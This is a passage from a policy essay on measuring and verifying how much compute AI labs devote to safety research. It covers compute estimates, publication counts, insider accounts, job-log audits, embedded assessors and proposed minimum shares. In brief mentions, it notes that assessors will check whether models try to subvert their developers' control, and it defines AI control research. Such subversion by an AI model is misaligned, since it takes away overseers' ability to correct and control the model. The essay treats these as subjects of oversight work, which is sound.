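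Outsiders also can't account for failed projects that were never published. They can multiply the compute reported for a published result by a factor that covers its pilots and failed runs. But if a team spends six months on a method that never works and publishes nothing, outsiders have no reported figure to adjust.

When a lab keeps a model's size secret, outsiders cannot accurately calculate the compute used in an experiment, even a published one. This was less of a problem in 2020, when OpenAI released details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. For a current commercial model, an outsider may know exactly how many tokens an alignment run used and still be wrong about its compute by a factor of ten or more. The error can go in either direction, and an outsider who assumes too large a model will calculate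 a "minimum" above the true figure.

Teams also share projects. If alignment researchers and infrastructure engineers build a training environment together, the lab may record the compute under either team, and outsiders can't tell which from a paper's author list. Even someone with full access would have to make arbitrary choices. Westover and Sheffield say the boundary of capabilities work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

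A lab's budgets can change several times a year, and its total compute may also be growing quickly. If a safety team has 8% of the lab's compute and keeps the same chips while the total quadruples, its share falls to 2%. Two employees could honestly report either figure if they were describing different times.

Outsiders also rarely know which chips a team uses, so they can't tell whether its share of the chips is larger than its share of the computing power.

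The delay before publication makes it hard to match a project's compute with the lab's total at the time of the work. The publication count includes a guess that successful results would appear about six months after the work. If a lab's research compute quadruples every year, dividing a project's compute by the total at the time of publication gives half the true share after a six-month delay, and a quarter after a year.

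### What chips, power and satellite images can show

Physical evidence is much better for estimating a lab's total capacity. According to Epoch AI, one megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which together have the computing power of 1,210 H100s. Analysts can also study individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

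Satellite images and purchase records don't show what a lab's chips are doing. Training a model organism for safety research involves the same kinds of operations as training a coding model, and a lab can run both jobs on the same chips an hour apart. Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but those serve every job in the building. Purchase records can't show how chips are used because a lab can reassign them after buying them.

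Safety work is also small compared with the error in these estimates. Anthropic's safety compute in the week it measured was equivalent to 50,000 to 69,000 H100s running continuously, which would need roughly 70 to 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The width of that interval is at least nine times the power needed for all the safety work, so Anthropic could have doubled its safety compute, or stopped it, without changing an outsider's estimate of its capacity.

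The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment of measuring how compute is used. It lists the allocation of compute to training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. That would help outsiders estimate research compute, but even a perfect measurement of the split would not reveal the share used for safety research, because safety research and other work both use training and inference. Fine-tuning a model organism counts as training, like most of the compute for a new flagship model, and testing the model organism counts as inference, like answering customers.

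Tools for verifying individual jobs could eventually do more, but they aren't ready to use, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). David, who writes as a non-expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and using methods such as inspectors and satellites. A satellite may be able to detect whether a large data centre is running, since one at full power gives off a lot of heat, but it can't distinguish a safety experiment from any other.

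A lab's own job records contain much of the information outsiders lack. Dean and Larsen want companies to log each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and datasets, along with any other jobs it started. In their example, a research job runs a script called "evals.py" on a set of reinforcement learning environments. The job could be testing whether a model cheats or how well it can program. Someone would have to read the code, and perhaps ask the job's owner, to find out.

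### Counting papers instead

Papers and blog posts are public, so outsiders can count them instead of estimating compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) did this for three labs.

| Lab | Publications | Period | Trend in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | Falling strongly |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023 onwards | Rising slightly |

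The author used a program to collect each publication's title and date, then had Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, use the title to estimate the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each lab to show how the share of its publications about safety changed over time. The labs' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. The author concluded that people judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally, despite Anthropic's reputation as the safety company.

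The method can misclassify publications because a title often doesn't reveal a project's purpose. Rounding can make this worse. If ten publications each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four of them should be, but rounding each chance down to zero gives a count of zero.

Missing publications may matter more. One commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program probably didn't search, so some of Anthropic's apparent decline could come from where it publishes. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

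Secrecy about capabilities makes safety look like a larger part of a lab's research than it is. Suppose a lab completes 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes one paper on each of 10 safety projects and 9 capabilities projects. Safety then accounts for 53% of its papers but 10% of its projects.

Even a complete count of publications wouldn't measure compute, because it gives every publication the same weight. Fine-tuning for *Model Spec Midtraining* cost about $150 by the earlier estimate, while Anthropic's study of automated researchers on ten alignment problems cost at least $39,000, or 260 times as much. The gap between safety and capabilities papers can be even wider. If a lab publishes five safety papers that used $20,000 of compute each and five capabilities papers that used $5 million each, safety accounts for half of the papers but 0.4% of the compute.

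The author suggested counting preprints instead of blog posts and weighting them by the number of authors. That would better measure researchers' effort, but a paper with twenty authors can still use less compute than a paper with two.

Larger counts have the same problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about 12%, were about safety and reliability. The data cover universities as well as companies, and reliability is a broader subject than alignment, so the 12% has no clear relation to the share of compute any lab gives to safety.

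IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted only safety papers, and found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. If each had used as much compute as Gemma Scope, the total would be 3.7 million H100-hours. Anthropic's safety work used more than twice that in one week of July 2026. The labs had far fewer chips when they did the earlier work, but the comparison shows that a long list of papers can represent very little compute.

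A count can also miss an entire kind of research. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum discussion of that count, notes that the count included no papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. A lab that ran large control experiments and kept the results private would look the same in the count as one that ran none.

### What insiders can add

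Current and former employees can describe work that a lab never published, so they can lower the ceiling, which papers can't do. For example, Kahn's sources knew that the Superalignment team had received far less than the promised 20% and that executives had refused its requests for more. Records of chip purchases or electricity use wouldn't show either fact.

Calculating a share requires both the compute used for safety and the lab's total compute, and a researcher may know only one of these well. OpenAI had between 100,000 and 190,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, depending on how fast its fleet grew afterwards. A researcher whose team had 2,000 of them would report a share of 2% if they believed the lower total and about 1% if they believed the higher one. Members of one team may also know little about safety work elsewhere in the company, so they can describe their own shortage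 accurately without knowing how much compute the company gives to safety overall.

Relying on insiders' memories adds to the uncertainty. Their estimate of 1% to 2% for the Superalignment team appeared almost two years after OpenAI disbanded the team. The true share probably changed from quarter to quarter, and insiders may best remember the months when they were most short of chips.

People who leave after a dispute over resources may also remember their share of compute as smaller than it was. Current employees who want to keep their jobs or protect the value of their equity have a reason to overstate it. OpenAI's exit agreements included a clause under which former employees could lose their equity for criticising the company or, as Kahn reported, even for acknowledging the clause. Such terms discourage critics more than supporters, so the public record may be too favourable. But the people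 who speak despite the risk may be the angriest, which could make the record too negative. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

Several insiders are more convincing than one only if they learned the facts separately. If six people all saw the same quarterly budget, their agreement adds little to what one of them could report. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems began, which suggests they weren't repeating an agreed story and makes their agreement about the 20% more credible.

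### Which claims the evidence rules out

Several pieces of weak evidence can be persuasive together. Suppose an outsider has three pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if safety's share of compute is below 20% as it would be if the share were above 50%. Together they favour the lower share by 27 to 1 if they are independent, but by only 3 to 1 if they all come from the same leaked budget.

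A company wants its safety share to look high, and former employees with a grievance may make it look low, so the truth probably lies between their figures. But no lab seems to have figures from both sources for the same period. Anthropic has published its share, but no insider has publicly given a different one. Insiders have estimated the Superalignment team's share, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

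The available evidence is still strong enough to reject three claims:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gave the Superalignment team 20% of its compute | Leike's public complaints, the agreement among Kahn's sources, and OpenAI's failure to give senators a figure |
| Labs' papers account for most of their safety compute | Anthropic's 6%, and the chip-hours available to the Superalignment team |
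| Anthropic gave most of its research compute to safety in the week it measured, under its own definition | Anthropic's 6% |

The second claim would still be false even if the estimates contained large errors. Anthropic's 6% is about a thousand times the high estimate for its six projects. If the true share were 1%, and Anthropic had published ten times as much work as those projects, its papers would still account for only about 6% of its safety compute.

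Outsiders can't yet confirm the 6% figure, so the case against the third claim relies on Anthropic's incentives. If the true share were above 50%, Anthropic would have understated it by a factor of more than eight, even though a higher share would make the company look better. This argument doesn't apply to a broader definition of safety research that also counts work with both safety and capabilities benefits.

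A very low share is harder to rule out from incentives, because a company could benefit from exaggerating. If Anthropic's true share were 0.5%, it would have overstated its safety compute twelvefold, by more than $20 million in one week. An error that large seems unlikely for a company that plans to let outside evaluators monitor the same measurement, but Anthropic could have made part of it by generously classifying a few large training runs as safety research.

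Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have published a figure, and no insider at either lab appears to have given an estimate. The public evidence does not rule out a share of 1% or 15% at either lab.

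## What would let outsiders check the share?

Outsiders could check safety's share of a lab's compute if the lab logged every job on its chips, published regular totals and let an independent auditor inspect the log. Dean and Larsen proposed such a system in November 2026, and they estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors could then verify a large cut in capabilities research, but possibly not a safety share that is itself about 6%. Assessors from other organisations have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of their published assignments so far is to check how much compute goes to safety.

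### From a job log to a published share

Dean and Larsen call their system verified compute allocation disclosures. First, the company keeps a database of every job and the chip-hours it used. The entry for a research job also links to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it launched. These links save an auditor a lot of work, because one agent may start hundreds of experiments with the same purpose.

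For jobs that serve customers, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether it later trains on the results. It also links each monitoring job to the work it monitors. People who consider monitoring part of running a model could then count that compute in the model's total instead of under safety.

The company then converts all chip-hours to one unit. In the proposal's invented database, one training job uses 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200, or about 240,000 H100-hours by Epoch AI's conversion. The company has to publish its conversion ratios, because they affect safety's share whenever safety teams use different chips from other teams.

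AI models and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and the company estimates how much capacity was idle. The idle estimate helps an auditor notice missing jobs, because logged and idle hours should add up to the fleet's total capacity. A million H100-equivalents supply 336 million H100-hours in two weeks. If 7% were idle, as in the paper's example, about 24 million H100-hours would go unused, slightly more than Anthropic's safety work would use in that time at the rate it measured in July. A careless estimate of idle capacity could therefore hide as much compute as a whole safety programme uses.

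The company publishes the result, for example every two weeks. Each report gives the overall split, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report.

The project descriptions could be especially useful for measuring safety's share. If a tenth of the compute that a company reported as non-capabilities research was really capabilities research, there is about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that 30 random picks would include none of it. If only 2% was mislabelled, a single report would include none of it more than half the time, but a year of reports would contain 780 picks and almost certainly include some. This assumes that the descriptions are honest and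 that readers can recognise a mislabelled project.

Readers could also use the descriptions to separate safety from other non-capabilities research, such as narrow product development. If 20 of the 30 projects were about safety, safety would account for about two thirds of that compute, with a 95% interval of 49% to 81%. A year of similar reports would narrow the interval to about 63–70%.

### Ways to cheat

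Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company determined to evade a slowdown. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

They worry most that a company could cheat by classifying capabilities research as something else or by using another company's compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from August 2026, gives an example of the second. A lab could have an outside company generate training data or practice answers for reinforcement learning, then buy the results. The lab's log would accurately record all of its own compute but leave out much of the compute behind its next model.

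Companies can understate their capabilities research without lying. Managers who have to keep it below a limit will naturally prefer to label a borderline project as something else, or to have an outside supplier do the work. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly deny both practices in each report, so that a company using either would have to make a false statement.

Executives might still lie, or staff might mislead their own leaders. Dean and Larsen hope companies will publish the figures somewhere false reports carry penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

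Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers have agreements that the lab won't keep their conversations, so the log would record how many tokens they used but not what for. A lab could disguise its own research as such a customer's work.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen's estimate of about 6% assumes additional auditing measures and a company under strong pressure to cheat. They made it for verifying a slowdown, so it probably measures how much capabilities research a company could hide or mislabel. That is very different from a 6% error in the safety total.

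The table shows what each meaning would imply for a lab that uses half its compute for research and reports that 6% of that research compute goes to safety. It assumes the worst case, in which the whole error inflates the reported safety share.

| What the 6% is a share of | Possible overstatement of safety's share | Lowest true share |
|---|---|---|
| The reported safety compute | 0.4 percentage points | 5.6% |
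| Research compute | 6 percentage points | 0% |
| All compute | 12 percentage points | 0% |

If the error is 6% of research compute or of all compute, the audit total alone would be consistent with the lab doing no safety research. The same error would hardly matter for a slowdown like the one in Dean and Larsen's example. If the company hid 6 percentage points of capabilities research beyond the reported 19%, that research would still have fallen from 64% of all compute to 25%.

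However, the worst case is unlikely. A company could also hide capabilities research among its customer jobs or on supposedly idle chips, which would leave the safety figure unchanged. If most of the reported safety research were fake, the randomly chosen project descriptions would probably reveal it.

### What assessors have seen inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had some of the access an auditor would need. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, without payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark results.

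METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. These conclusions are about the pace of research, so they don't provide an independent check on how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

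Readers have disagreed about the role of compute in METR's results. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Detailed figures for Anthropic's research compute would make it much easier to judge between the two estimates.

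Even with heavy redactions, an assessor can usefully tell the public whether a company's claim is right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted evidence. An assessor with similar rights could publish its own estimate of the share of compute that goes to safety research without releasing any job records.

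Checking the share might not take many people. Suppose an auditor drew 1,000 entries from a complete job log, choosing each job with probability proportional to its compute. If 6% of the entries were safety research, the sampling error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. At an hour per entry, the review would take one person 25 working weeks, slightly less than the total time METR's staff spent at Anthropic. Disagreements over what counts as safety research would add error that a larger sample wouldn't reduce.

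Anthropic's plans come closest to an audit of this kind. Anthropic wrote in its September proposal for public measurements that it would embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their work would include monitoring measurements such as the division of compute. If they can publish their findings, they could confirm or correct the 6% and show whether July was a typical month.

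### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced a similar programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Their assignments, as described, don't include examining how OpenAI divides its compute.

| Organisation | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
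| Goodfire | Using interpretability to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitors |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

The assessors will still see some information that would help with a compute estimate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, which includes source code, training data, technical documentation and conversations with researchers. METR will also be able to examine records from the reinforcement learning run. But even a full account of that run would not show how much compute safety teams received elsewhere in the company.

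The terms limit what the assessors can publish. Apollo Research can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously hinder checking a compute pledge, since information about the Superalignment team's shortfall came mainly from employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

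Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused, so the public would learn if OpenAI declined a request for compute records.

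In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but welcomes the programme as a first step and thinks the four organisations are good choices.

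### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law appears to require a company to disclose how much compute, money or staff time it gives to safety research.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks appropriate resources, including compute. But the code doesn't set a minimum amount, and it doesn't appear to require companies to publish the amount they provide.

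Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first add compute disclosures to their SB 53 frameworks, then move them to financial reports or another channel with more serious liability. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. In the week that Anthropic measured, one percentage point of its research compute cost roughly $4 million to $5 million, so a $1 million fine might not deter a company from exaggerating.

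Financial reports are a realistic alternative because investors already receive some of this information. Anthropic's IPO filing separates research and development from serving customers, and a company could add a line for safety research. Investors who relied on a false figure might be able to sue, and the company's accountants would have a reason to ask how it classified its computing jobs.

### Proposed minimum shares

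Several people have proposed that labs give safety a minimum share of their resources. Gan cites Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries as well as compute, and ethical use is broader than alignment, so we can't tell from Anthropic's 6% how close the company is to that target. If the same third applied to research compute alone, Anthropic's safety compute would have to increase five- to sixfold.

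| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Share of what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least one third | Research and development budgets | Immediately |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | About 5%, rising to about 25% | All compute | When the government introduces the rule |
| ptd, November 2026 | 25%, rising later | Compute | When models score 205 on Epoch AI's index |

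In the week Anthropic measured, its safety work used an estimated 3% to 4.2% of the company's total compute. That share would have to be 1.2 to 1.7 times as large to reach the AI Futures Project's starting minimum of 5%, and six to eight times as large to reach 25%.

ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The threshold of 205 points comes with a similar comparison. The most damaging AI attack so far cost an estimated $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the best public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, it would be about 150 times as great at 205. Damage of $440 billion to $880 billion would then be comparable to the $700 billion attributed to the Chernobyl disaster.

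ptd acknowledges that this reasoning is heavily simplified. The 25% has a further problem, because most of a nuclear plant's safety costs go to protecting that plant. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the compute for safeguard classifiers and monitoring, so the comparison says little about how much a lab should spend on finding new safety methods.

A minimum safety share is also harder to enforce than a complete pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would need to observe for each kind of rule. For a pause in which every chip serves customers, the regulator only needs to know that no compute trains or improves models. It also has to know how the company classifies its compute if the rule is a minimum safety share.

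### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project would avoid much of the classification problem by counting only research that a company publishes. The company would have to release the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

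This would also solve the main problem with estimates based on papers, because unpublished work would no longer count towards the requirement. An auditor would still need to check the chip-hours, but anyone could read the research and judge whether it was useful.

Requiring researchers to publish their code has a disadvantage, because some of the best safety research uses a lab's most valuable secrets. Researchers might avoid experimenting on the newest models, or study a simplified system and learn less about the real one. The AI Futures Project suggests letting them keep certain details private, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and appeal to an auditor for further exceptions.

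The minimum share would start at about 5% so that the damage would be tolerable if the rule failed and companies effectively used all of that compute for capabilities research. The government would raise the minimum only after it had seen that the published work was improving safety without speeding up AI progress too much. Alternatively, auditors could let the research stay private but estimate how much the company gained from any improvements to its models.

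### Where extra safety compute should come from

A lab that has to give safety more compute must take it from customers or from capabilities research, unless it has idle chips. Gan compares the two options in a mathematical model of a lab that initially gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

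Taking chips from customers reduces their service but doesn't slow AI progress. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new advance, but it also exposes people to each model's risks for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models.

Whether taking the extra safety compute from customers or from capabilities research causes the smaller loss depends largely on what happens to the chips when capabilities research ends. If customers would then receive more than 63.5% of the lab's compute, they lose a lot from a delay, and taking the extra compute from them now causes the smaller loss. If they would receive less, taking it from capabilities research does.

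In the baseline scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and the lab does more of its safety research early. This lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% starting probability is the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the result shows how the model behaves and is not a forecast.

Which source of compute for safety research is cheaper also depends on how the lab divides its compute now. If capabilities research takes more than about 64%, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it freed. Gan points out that at least 73% of compute spending in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts was for something other than paying customers. Some of that presumably went to safety research, idle chips and other internal uses, and if these made up more than 9 of the 73 percentage points, capabilities research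 would fall below the 64% threshold. A published breakdown of compute would therefore show how much safety research gets now and help decide which other use should give up compute to expand it.

### Objections to targets and disclosure

The most serious objection to a minimum share is that it rewards labs for relabelling capabilities research as safety research. In Dean and Larsen's ledger, safety research takes at most 4% of all compute and capabilities research takes 64%. The lab could reach a 25% minimum by relabelling a third of its capabilities research, without changing any experiments. Random checks would make this harder, but the company could still argue that training runs that improve both safety and capabilities count as safety research.

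A target measured in chip-hours also rewards inefficiency. If a safety team's code runs at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the same experiments take twice as many chip-hours, and the team appears to get twice the support. Managers might favour large projects over better small ones, and would have less reason to look for something like the small but effective advice dataset in *Teaching Claude Why*. These are better arguments against a high minimum than against disclosure, because readers can compare a published share with the research it produced.

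Labs may also object that disclosure would help their rivals. A report every two weeks could show when a company had started a large training run, since capabilities research would suddenly take more of its compute. Publishing the figures a few months late would remove much of their value to competitors, and auditors could still see them immediately. Broad percentages are also probably less revealing than the details Anthropic had METR redact. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to publish records of their pretraining loss, which arguably reveal more about the quality of their methods than a safety percentage would.
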